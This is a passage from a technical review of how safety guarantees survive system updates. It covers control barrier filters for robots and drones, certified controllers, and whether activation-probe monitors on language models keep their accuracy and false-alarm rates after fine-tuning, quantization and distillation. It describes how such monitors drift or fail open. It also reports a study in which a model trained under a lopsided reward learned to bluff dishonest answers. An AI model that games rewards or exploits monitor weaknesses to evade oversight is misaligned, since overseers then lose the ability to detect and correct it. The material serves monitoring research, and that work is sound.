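If every gust pushes the robot towards the wall at full strength, the robot settles at 0.8 and an allowance of 0.05 is exactly right. But if each push is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, the robot hovers around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, which leaves it more than seven standard deviations from the edge of the safe set.

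The same gap appears in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* by Wang, Wu and Singh (2026). They proved that an ordinarily trained pendulum controller would reach its goal safely if each next state was off by at most 0.0015. In simulations with random errors of up to 0.05, 33 times as large, the controller still succeeded every time. But errors of 0.01 reduced its success rate to 39% when an adversary chose them to do the most harm.

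Errors from a policy update fall between random and adversarial errors. No adversary chooses them, but a fine-tuned policy can repeat the same mistake every time the system returns to a state. Good results with random errors are therefore weak evidence that an update is harmless.

Better algorithms can reduce the conservatism caused by loose bounds without new data about the machine. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a new training method with the previous best one on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. With the new method, the quadrotor could be proven to return to its target from a region 164 times as large, and verification was more than 11 times faster. The method also trains the controller, so tighter bounds may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the smaller region in the earlier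 work was evidently not a physical limit of the quadrotor.

### Narrowing the allowance with data

An *adaptive control barrier function* reduces the allowance for the unknown as the machine collects data. Taylor and Ames proposed early versions in 2020, and Lopez, Slotine and How then developed robust versions. According to Fisher and colleagues, the robust versions removed jitter from the original design and allowed data to reduce conservatism. These methods assume the equations are known except for a few constants.

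One way to use the data is to keep a range of possible values and rule out those that contradict a measurement. Suppose the push in the example has a constant part between −0.045 and 0.045, plus jitter of at most 0.005 per step.

1. At x = 0.7, the filter aims for 0.66, but the robot lands at 0.68. The total push was therefore 0.02.
2. Jitter explains at most 0.005 of this, so the constant part is between 0.015 and 0.025.
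3. The filter now corrects for a push of 0.02. The estimate could be wrong by 0.005 and the jitter could add another 0.005, so the allowance falls from 0.05 to 0.01.
4. The next time the robot is at 0.7, the filter can aim for 0.70.

Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* that a filter of this kind keeps the system safe while it learns. They shrink the safe set by an amount proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error recovers three quarters of the lost margin. Engineers can design the estimator separately from the filter, but the estimator must supply a range that contains the true value and a best estimate within that range. It must also limit how far the estimate can jump in one step, because the barrier function may depend on the estimate, and a jump would then move the edge of the safe set.

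Liu and colleagues assume that the unknown values stay constant. If the push in the example later rose to 0.045, a filter that still corrected for 0.02 would let an aggressive policy take the robot to about 0.95, well outside the safe set. The next measurement would reveal the problem, because no push between 0.015 and 0.025 could produce that measurement.

Narrowing the range also requires varied data, as Åström pointed out for earlier adaptive controllers. The error-based buffer of Fisher and colleagues does not need varied data because it depends only on the tracking error, the distance between the machine and its reference model. The controller can learn to follow the reference model closely without identifying every unknown number. If the tracking error in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the reference model could go up to 0.79 instead of 0.7, and the robot would still stay within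 0.8.

The proof for this buffer requires the safe set to be large compared with the initial uncertainty, since the tracking error may be large at first. Fisher and colleagues offer a second design that doesn't have that requirement and also covers motors of unknown strength.

### A filter that measures its own error

Wind around a drone rarely fits an equation with a few unknown constants. Pan and colleagues therefore use a neural network to learn the disturbance during flight, and measure how wrong the network is:

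1. The network learns the difference between the known model and the observed motion. The program retrains it on recent data, about twice a second.
2. After each update, the program discards the old network's errors and records the new network's errors on fresh data. Ten times a second, it uses conformal prediction to turn these into an error limit, giving recent errors more weight.
3. A hundred times a second, the filter finds the action closest to the desired one that is safe for every disturbance within the error limit.

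The allowance is large while the network's predictions are poor and shrinks as they improve. Retraining happens alongside the control loop, so it doesn't slow the filter down.

Pan and colleagues derive the error limit in two ways. The first is approximate because it estimates the true disturbance from differences between successive measured states. The second has a proof, but it adds a term for how sharply the true and learned disturbances can vary and how fast the state can change. More accurate predictions don't remove this term, and for real wind, engineers would have to guess how sharply the disturbance varies.

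In the main simulation, a robot tried to follow a circle of radius 2 metres that lay entirely inside an obstacle of radius 3 metres, so the filter had to hold it back constantly. The robot's average distance from the obstacle's surface shows how cautious the filter was. Without disturbance, this distance was 0.04 metres. The table gives the distance in metres under three disturbances, averaged over ten runs.

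| Filter | Pull towards the obstacle | Push away from it | Alternating pull and push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with a worst-case allowance | 1.61 | 2.96 | 1.59 |
| Adaptive, with known form and hand tuning | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.28, but unsafe 42.5% of the time |
| Learned online, approximate limit | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Learned online, proven limit | 1.10 | 1.45 | 2.62 |

The approximate version removed most of the conservatism and had no safety violations. The hand-tuned adaptive filter did slightly better under the steady pull, because it assumed the correct form of the disturbance and had to estimate only its strength. When the disturbance alternated, that assumption was wrong and the robot entered the obstacle. Even under the steady pull, the same filter was unsafe 94% of the time when poorly tuned.

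The proven version was less conservative than the robust filter under steady disturbances, but more conservative when the disturbance alternated. In a simulation with several obstacles and alternating disturbances, it kept the robot 2.91 metres away, compared with 1.57 metres for the robust filter. The largest reductions in conservatism therefore came without the proof.

The error limit in these simulations was also meant to cover the true disturbance only 60% of the time, and in the single-obstacle runs the approximate version covered it 59–67% of the time. Pan and colleagues chose 60% because a higher target made the filter too cautious at the start. A miss causes a violation only if the extra disturbance pushes the robot the wrong way when it has no room to spare, which may explain why there were no violations. But 60% confidence at each moment is a very weak guarantee for a whole run.

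The approximate version was also tested on a real 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure of eight in a wind of 7.6 m/s, with a 90% target. The quadrotor had to stay at least a metre from the centres of two obstacles. The table shows averages over five flights of each type.

| Filter | Average distance from the obstacles (m) | Share of time too close |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0.13 | 0.00% |
| Robust | 0.27 | 0.06% |
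| Adaptive, constant disturbance | 0.06 | 53.01% |
| Learned online from 500 samples | 0.18 | 1.43% |
| Learned online from 2,400 samples | 0.16 | 0.38% |
| Trained in advance | 0.14 | 0.41% |
| Trained in advance, then fine-tuned | 0.12 | 1.38% |

The learned filters regained most of the distance lost to the wind, but they broke the one-metre limit more often than the robust filter did. With 2,400 samples before the first update, the quadrotor came about half a centimetre too close, for about half a second of a 150-second flight. With 500 samples, it came about 12 centimetres too close.

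After the network was fine-tuned on another 150 seconds of flight, the average distance fell, but the time spent too close more than tripled. Five flights are too few to establish that fine-tuning was the cause, but they do show that engineers can't judge an update to such a model by how much less conservative it makes it.

### Certificates trained to tolerate changes

Engineers can also train a certificate in advance to tolerate any disturbance up to a certain size, instead of learning the disturbance during operation. Wang and colleagues do this for certificates that prove the system both avoids the unsafe set and reaches a goal. The certificate function V must fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches the goal. As in the margin test for policy updates, the certificate therefore tolerates any error δ in the next state that is smaller than ε/L, where L limits how much V changes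 per unit of change in the state.

Multiplying V by ten would not help, because ε and L would both grow tenfold. The training has to make V flatter without making it fall more slowly. Wang and colleagues compare three ways to do this:

- They penalize the network if an upper bound on L exceeds a chosen limit.
- They require V to fall by an extra L·δ at every sampled state.
- They search near each predicted next state for the point where V is highest, and train V to fall even there.

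The penalty on L gave the largest proven tolerances. The tolerance rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084 for the pendulum and from 0.0094 to 0.0172 for a simulated spacecraft docking task. With adversarial errors of 0.03 in the docking task, the ordinary controller succeeded 41% of the time, while the controller trained with the penalty succeeded every time.

Training on the worst points found by the search worked best for the pendulum at an error of 0.01, succeeding 89% of the time, compared with 70% for the penalty. But it generalized poorly in the docking task. At an error of 0.05, five times the size used in training, it succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary controller.

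This tolerance also covers some policy updates. If fine-tuning never moves the pendulum's next state by more than 0.0084 in any coordinate, the certificate remains valid. Engineers still have to prove that bound over all states, for example with differential verification. Changes in the dynamics also count toward the same limit.

The known drawback is that training has trouble converging if the limit on L is too low. Wang and colleagues therefore search for the lowest workable limit by training repeatedly, with up to 12 hours for each attempt. A flatter function might also lead to a slower route to the goal. Their success rate would not show this, because it counts any run that reaches the goal within 200 steps.

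### The measured costs side by side

Staying certified can reduce performance in different ways, so a method that shows no loss on one measure may show a large loss on another. The table includes methods from earlier sections. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Approach | Performance lost | Probability of success given up | Flexibility lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case allowance (Pan and colleagues) | Distance from obstacles doubled, from 0.13 to 0.27 m | – | Disturbance must stay within the allowance | Runs at every control step |
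| Allowance learned online (Pan and colleagues) | Distance rose from 0.13 to 0.16 m | Too close 0.38% of the time | About 20 s of data needed first | Retraining about twice a second |
| Certificate trained for tolerance (Wang and colleagues) | – | None within the tolerance | Next state may shift by at most 0.0084 (pendulum) | Up to 12 hours per training attempt |
| Certified parameter region (Anisimov and colleagues) | None on the small grids | New task solved in 88% of runs, not 100%, on the largest grid | Weights must stay in a box | – |
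| Old certificate reused (Lutz and colleagues) | None, as the policy is unchanged | Guarantee of 0.59, not 0.62 | Policy must stay fixed | 0.33 s, compared with 192 s for refinement |
| Local repair (Lv and colleagues) | 16.2% of reward | None | Policy fixed outside the repaired box | 11 to 86 s after the first obstacle |
| Filter near new obstacles (Lv and colleagues) | 6% less reward than local repair on one benchmark | 3% of runs failed on that benchmark | None for the policy | 573 s over 200 runs, compared with 96 s for repair |
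| Verified backup controller (Damare and colleagues) | Took over about three steps early | None in the tests | Needs a verified backup | – |

These figures come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Local repair and a filter can be compared more directly because Lv and colleagues tested both on the same obstacles. On their first benchmark, the filter's average reward was 1.7% lower than the repaired policy's after one new obstacle and 6% lower after three. The number of interventions over 200 runs rose from 622 to 1,354. A filter corrects one action at a time, while repair can change the policy so that it needs fewer corrections.

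The 16.2% loss from local repair probably overstates how much certification reduces performance. The loss is measured against the original policy, which had no guarantee of avoiding the new obstacles. Any safe policy, certified or not, might need a detour around them. A fairer baseline would be the best uncertified policy that avoids all the obstacles.

A certificate can also preserve safety without preserving performance on the original task. In the Poisoned Apple tests by Anisimov and colleagues, the agent confined to a certified box during fine-tuning still avoided every poisoned apple on the original task, but its reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. Unconstrained fine-tuning reduced the reward by the same amount, so the box neither caused nor prevented the loss.

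## Do monitors that read a language model's activations survive fine-tuning?

Most of the methods described so far preserve or renew a proof. Activation probes have no proof, only measured accuracy, and how much of that accuracy survives an update depends on the metric. After one update, a probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but it raised 15 times as many false alarms.

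### How a linear probe works

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called its *activations*. To train a *linear probe*, developers run labelled prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum, the prompt's score, is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. They then choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm, and freeze both the probe's weights and the threshold.

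The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

Fine-tuning can change a model's activations without changing what the model does. If it doubles one activation and halves the weights that the next layer applies to it, the model's answers stay the same, but that activation contributes twice as much to a frozen probe's score. Ordinary training scores only the model's outputs, so it doesn't discourage such changes. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, describes something similar in real models, whose internal features remain relevant after fine-tuning but change in distribution.

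The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a prompt lies. An update can disturb the score in two ways:

- It can rotate the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. If the two groups form equal, round clouds and the rotation angle is θ, the frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. It keeps 87% at 30° and half at 60°.
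- It can push all prompts along the probe's direction. The separation is then unchanged, but every score rises or falls.

### What AUROC and the operating point measure

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 5, and two harmless ones score 1 and 4. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 4.5, the monitor catches one of the two harmful prompts and raises no false alarms. Now suppose an update adds 2 to every score. AUROC is still 0.75, but at the same threshold the monitor catches both harmful prompts and flags one harmless one. Its *operating point*, the pair of detection and false-alarm rates at the chosen threshold, has moved from 50% and 0% to 100% and 50%.

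Rotating the separating direction reduces AUROC. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 means their averages are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. A 30° rotation then lowers AUROC to about 0.87, and a 60° rotation lowers it to about 0.74.

### Which updates damage the ranking?

The broadest test of AUROC after routine updates comes from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. It used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four monitors:

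- harmful requests;
- personal information in a text;
- high-stakes situations, using synthetic examples;
- requests that a model should refuse, as opposed to safe ones that merely sound dangerous.

Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples, and Duan reserved 30% of them for testing. Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, using a different 85% of the training examples for each probe. Every probe read the activations at the prompt's last token.

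Duan then applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Three were adapters, one each for general instructions, safety, and removing personal information. Another three merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last was a safety adapter trained on a quantized model. Some quantized versions were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations (cells) of model, monitor, update, layer and probe.

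| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
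| Adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the cut-off of 0.05. With any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantized cells had a large drop, compared with more than 35% in each of the three adapter groups. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, which usually leaves the activations nearly unchanged too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

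The percentages are less certain than 2,520 cells might suggest. Merging an adapter barely changes the computation, and almost the same cells failed with merged and unmerged adapters, so the merged ones add little independent evidence. The main comparison uses only four trained adapters per model. When Duan trained the safety adapter from three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with a typical drop of 0.037.

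The monitors also differed greatly. The table combines results from all twelve updates. For its last column, Duan chose a new threshold after each update to keep false alarms at 1%.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −7 points |
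| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −12 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3 points |

Because these shares include quantized models, they make the monitors look more robust than they are after fine-tuning alone. Only 16 of the 840 quantized cells had a large drop, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuned cells for the personal-information monitor (82%) must have had a large drop.

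Part of the gap between the monitors comes from the AUROC scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.05 from 0.848 means losing about a fifth of the separation between the groups, while the same fall from 0.993 means losing more than a third. A smaller loss of separation was therefore enough to push the personal-information probes past the cut-off. But those probes were also more fragile, since their median drop corresponds to losing about 32% of the separation, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

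Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad feature such as harmfulness. One of the adapters, tested both merged and unmerged, also retrained how the model handles personal information. But the safety adapter left the refusal probes comparatively stable, so fine-tuning that targets a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for that behaviour.

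Duan also trained a program to predict the damage before anyone tests the updated model, using information such as the kind of update, the layer and the geometry of the old activations. If developers could recheck only 30% of the cells, choosing them by the program's ranking would catch as many as 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods would. The advantage was small when the program ranked cells from a language model it had not been trained on.

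### The signal had moved

A fall in AUROC could mean that fine-tuning erased the information the probe relied on or moved it. Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still present in those cells.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides further evidence that post-training need not destroy such signals. The paper tests probes that classify statements as true or false, using OLMo-3, a family of models whose developers also released the intermediate versions. Newly fitted probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the original model, regardless of how many labelled examples they had.

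New probes need labelled examples, so Duan tried a cheaper repair called *realignment*:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a linear map that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
3. Pass the activations of each new prompt through this map before giving them to the old probe.

If the update only rotated the activations by 30°, for example, the map would rotate them back. Nobody has to label the prompts, because the old model's activations show where the map should send the new model's activations for each prompt. But developers need to keep the old model, or its activations on a stored set of prompts.

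Of 216 cells that Duan selected for this test, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the results were well above it. For the personal-information monitor, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made performance worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

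### Freezing the threshold as well

Duan didn't report how many false alarms a monitor would raise if its threshold stayed the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 updates between publicly released models. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in total.

They trained probes to detect harmful requests on the older model of each pair, using the layer that worked best in that model. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. To make the results depend less on the choice of prompts, they averaged over five probes and 1,000 splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

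The table shows seven of the 18 cells. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, and a *chat model* has had further training to follow instructions.

| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 times | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 times | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 times | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
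| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 times | 37% to 43% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second chat stage | 1.05 times | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table shows a ratio of 17.4 instead of 15 because it averages many separate ratios. A service that received 100,000 harmless prompts a day would go from about 1,000 false alarms a day to about 15,000. In the last row, the monitor flagged almost no harmless prompts but also missed most of the harmful ones.

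None of the 18 cells had a change in AUROC larger than 0.0058. By Duan's criteria, none was stale.

Shire and Kim define a monitor as *failing closed* if its false-alarm rate at least doubles, and *failing open* if the rate falls by half or more. Ten cells failed closed, one failed open, and seven did neither. Four of the ten were borderline because their uncertainty ranges included the doubling threshold.

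Eight of the ten came from a first group of nine cells, which all started from a base model. In a second group, mostly updates between chat models, only three of nine failed. Shire and Kim don't attribute this difference to the kind of update, because the groups also differed in how the models received the prompts. In the first group, even the chat models received plain text without their usual formatting. In three of the second group's updates, the formatting changed along with the weights, and the results for those three depended on which tokens the probe read.

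### Why false alarms can multiply while AUROC stays the same

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new average, and 3.4% of harmless prompts exceed it. AUROC doesn't change, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts rise by the same amount.

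Suppose also that harmful prompts score two standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, with the same spread. AUROC is then 0.92, and the three cases compare as follows:

| Change in every score | False alarms | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |

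The false-alarm rate is so sensitive because it depends on the thin upper tail of the curve. If the curve had moved without changing shape, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would have raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%.

A change in spread has a similar effect. If the scores of harmless prompts become 20% more spread out around the same average, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2.6%. AUROC again stays the same if the update stretches all scores by the same factor.

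Shire and Kim tested how much of the damage these two changes explain. They took the old scores of harmless prompts, shifted and stretched them to have the new average and spread, and counted how many exceeded the threshold. This estimated the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells, which came from the second group of updates and covered several layers. Many of those cells had hardly changed, but among the 22 that had, the method was accurate in 77%, compared with 41% when it used only the shift in the average. The calculation needs the scores from the updated model, so it can't predict the damage in advance.

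Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral base model themselves. After 25 steps of training, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with a safety dataset and 1.6 times with a general instruction dataset. The errors were largest at 25 steps and somewhat smaller at 100 and 400. They think safety training may move harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe, though they trained only one adapter for each dataset and length.

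### Checking and re-setting the threshold

After an update, developers can run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and compare the scores with the old ones. Shire and Kim estimate the new false-alarm rate from the average and standard deviation of the new scores. Suppose the old scores averaged −4 with a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold was −1.67. If the new scores average −3.4 with a standard deviation of 1.1, the threshold is 1.57 standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 5.8%. The check raises an alarm if the estimate is at least double or at most half the old rate.

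They compared this with other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from average and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of false alarms | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the stored prompts above the threshold works about as well as the bell-curve estimate and is simpler. The general test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected the most damage but raised an alarm for nearly half of the harmless changes. The AUROC criteria missed almost all of the damage.

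To correct the false-alarm rate, developers choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts under the new model. In the nine cells of the first group, this brought the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average.

A single reset of the threshold is less precise than that. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, and the true false-alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. Developers who want a guarantee can use a more cautious formula from conformal prediction. If they set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, they can be at least 95% confident that the true rate is no more than 1%, as long as the stored prompts are a random sample of the harmless prompts the monitor will receive.

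Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. When Mistral went from base to chat, detection rose from 40% to 79% at the frozen threshold. Resetting the threshold lowered it to 35%, slightly below the rate before the update, so the apparent improvement had come entirely from the many extra alarms.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the prompts the monitor will receive. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms rose by 17% on their main test set. On a separate set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, they rose to 2.2 times their previous number. Developers who checked only the main set would have missed the larger increase.

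Setting the threshold from live traffic instead of stored prompts is risky because the share of harmful prompts can change. Shire and Kim tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among all incoming scores. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the old and new samples, the false-alarm rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, because the additional harmful prompts pushed the threshold up. Someone who can tamper with the stored prompts or the update may also be able to defeat these checks.

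### Why realignment often left the false-alarm rate wrong

Realignment had restored AUROC in all of Duan's stale cells, so Shire and Kim tested whether it would also restore the operating point. Duan didn't specify how to fit the realignment map, so they tried two methods. *Ridge regression* finds the linear map that minimizes average squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. *Procrustes alignment* allows only rotations and reflections.

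They fitted the maps on stored harmless prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. The table shows how often the false-alarm rate was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Ridge regression | Procrustes alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First group of releases | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second group of releases | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Shire and Kim's own adapters | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

A map can be very good on average and still fail this test, because small errors can change the false-alarm rate without affecting the ranking of scores. If the map leaves scores 0.2 standard deviations too high, a 1% false-alarm rate becomes 1.7%. If it makes scores 10% less spread out around the right average, the rate falls to 0.5%.

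Ridge regression tends to reduce the spread because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. Shire and Kim suspected that this was the cause, but their evidence was mixed. A prediction about how much the spread would change failed, and which method did better depended on how they trained the probe. For Procrustes alignment, the remaining errors in average and spread explained the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. For ridge regression, they did so in only 56% of cases in the first group and 63% in the second.

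They also tested a simpler correction. Probes usually *standardise* each activation by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so developers can recompute these two numbers for the new model. This brought the false-alarm rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target when half the prompts were harmful, as in the probe's training data, but the rate was between 5 and 24 times its target when 99% of the traffic was harmless. Harmless prompts used to score below the average of the mixed training data. Recomputing the average from mostly harmless traffic moves it close to those prompts, which raises their scores.

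### Why the two studies reached different results

Duan found large drops in AUROC after more than 40% of adapter updates, while Shire and Kim found hardly any change in their 18 cells. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | False-alarm rate at least doubles or at least halves |
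| Models | Two chat models with 2 and 7 billion parameters | Base and chat models with up to 9 billion parameters |
| Updates | Quantization and newly trained adapters | Public releases and stages of chat training |
| Monitors | Four different topics | Harmful requests only |
| Layers | Six fixed layers, all counted | Mainly the layer that worked best before the update |
| Tokens read | The last token | An average over many tokens |
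| Training examples per probe | Up to about 600 | 3,200 |

The choice of layer explains part of the difference. When Shire and Kim looked at other layers, AUROC fell by up to 0.106, and Duan's figures include layers a developer might not have chosen. The choice of monitor also matters, since the personal-information monitor accounted for nearly half of Duan's large drops.

Which token a probe reads may also contribute. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes for information such as a text's authorship before and after post-training. Probes that read the text itself changed little, but post-training reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer. Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model begins to answer, so this reorganisation may have affected them more. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

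The difference between public releases and adapters can't fully explain why the studies' results differ. The adapters that Shire and Kim trained reduced AUROC by a median of only 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's study. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports results closer to Duan's, with average falls of 0.05 to 0.10 for standard probes after adapter training. Shire and Kim say they can't separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training, so the cause of the remaining difference is unknown.

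An update can damage the ranking, the threshold, or both, so the results are compatible, but they limit what each study can recommend. Duan's finding that quantization is nearly harmless applies to AUROC, and nobody has shown that thresholds are equally safe. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of compressed models in which a probe raised fewer alarms at a fixed threshold after *pruning*, which removes some of a model's weights. Re-setting the threshold of a probe that has lost much of its AUROC restores the false-alarm rate but doesn't repair the ranking, so more harmful prompts go undetected.

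### Probes carried through several stages of training

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages. They start with *supervised fine-tuning* on example answers, then train on preferences between answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. Several studies suggest that the first stage disturbs probes the most.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate probe at each stage of Olmo's training to detect whether a prompt looked like a test. The probe directions from all the post-training stages were almost identical (cosine of at least 0.998), but the base model's direction differed from them by about 44° in the 7-billion-parameter version and 34° in the 32-billion-parameter version. Shire and Kim found the same pattern in OLMo 2, where false alarms rose almost sixfold after supervised fine-tuning and by only about 5% after each of the next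 two stages. In Shire and Kim's study, however, supervised fine-tuning also introduced the chat format.

Shire and Kim cite two anonymous submissions that examined this more directly. *The Base Case* tested frozen probes across the training stages of two model families. The probes still ranked prompts well, but the false-alarm rate drifted from the 5% for which the threshold had been set. It drifted less when the starting model had already been post-trained. *Fighting the Drift* found that most of the gap between frozen and newly fitted probes appeared after the supervised stage. Realignment closed much of that gap but sometimes did worse than using the frozen probe without it.

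Updating a chat model can still damage a monitor. Duan's adapters were all trained on chat models, and in Shire and Kim's main tests, the only monitor that failed open did so when one Mistral chat model replaced another.

Long reinforcement learning can also gradually reduce a probe's accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether a probe could tell which task a prompt had assigned to a given name. As a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on coding, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. The accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's tests. The task was unrelated to safety, but the result shows that refitting can't always restore a probe's original accuracy.

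Developers also commonly make new models by *distillation*, training a base model on answers written by a stronger one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to distilled reasoning models and ordinary chat models made from the same bases.

The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine formula. Tsatsos suggests part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores. The formula assumes that activations within each group of prompts vary equally in all directions, but real activations vary much more in some directions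 than in others. Measuring the angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe on the updated model.

The thresholds transferred less well to the distilled models. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold, the score at which the estimated probability of harm is one half. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. Even the base-model rates would be too high for most uses, and they show that these probes partly detect alarming language rather than harm.

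A threshold can also fail because the model has learned to behave badly. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a proof, but rewarded "underivable" only with evidence that a program could check. In some runs, the model learned to bluff by answering "derivable" almost every time.

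A probe fitted before this training could still tell the two kinds of problem apart, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But in the runs where the model ended up dishonest, which is when developers would most need a warning, the probe's original threshold classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, just as the model did. In the runs where the model stayed honest or became honest again, the same threshold was right at least 91% of the time.

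## How can a monitor be kept valid while its model keeps training?

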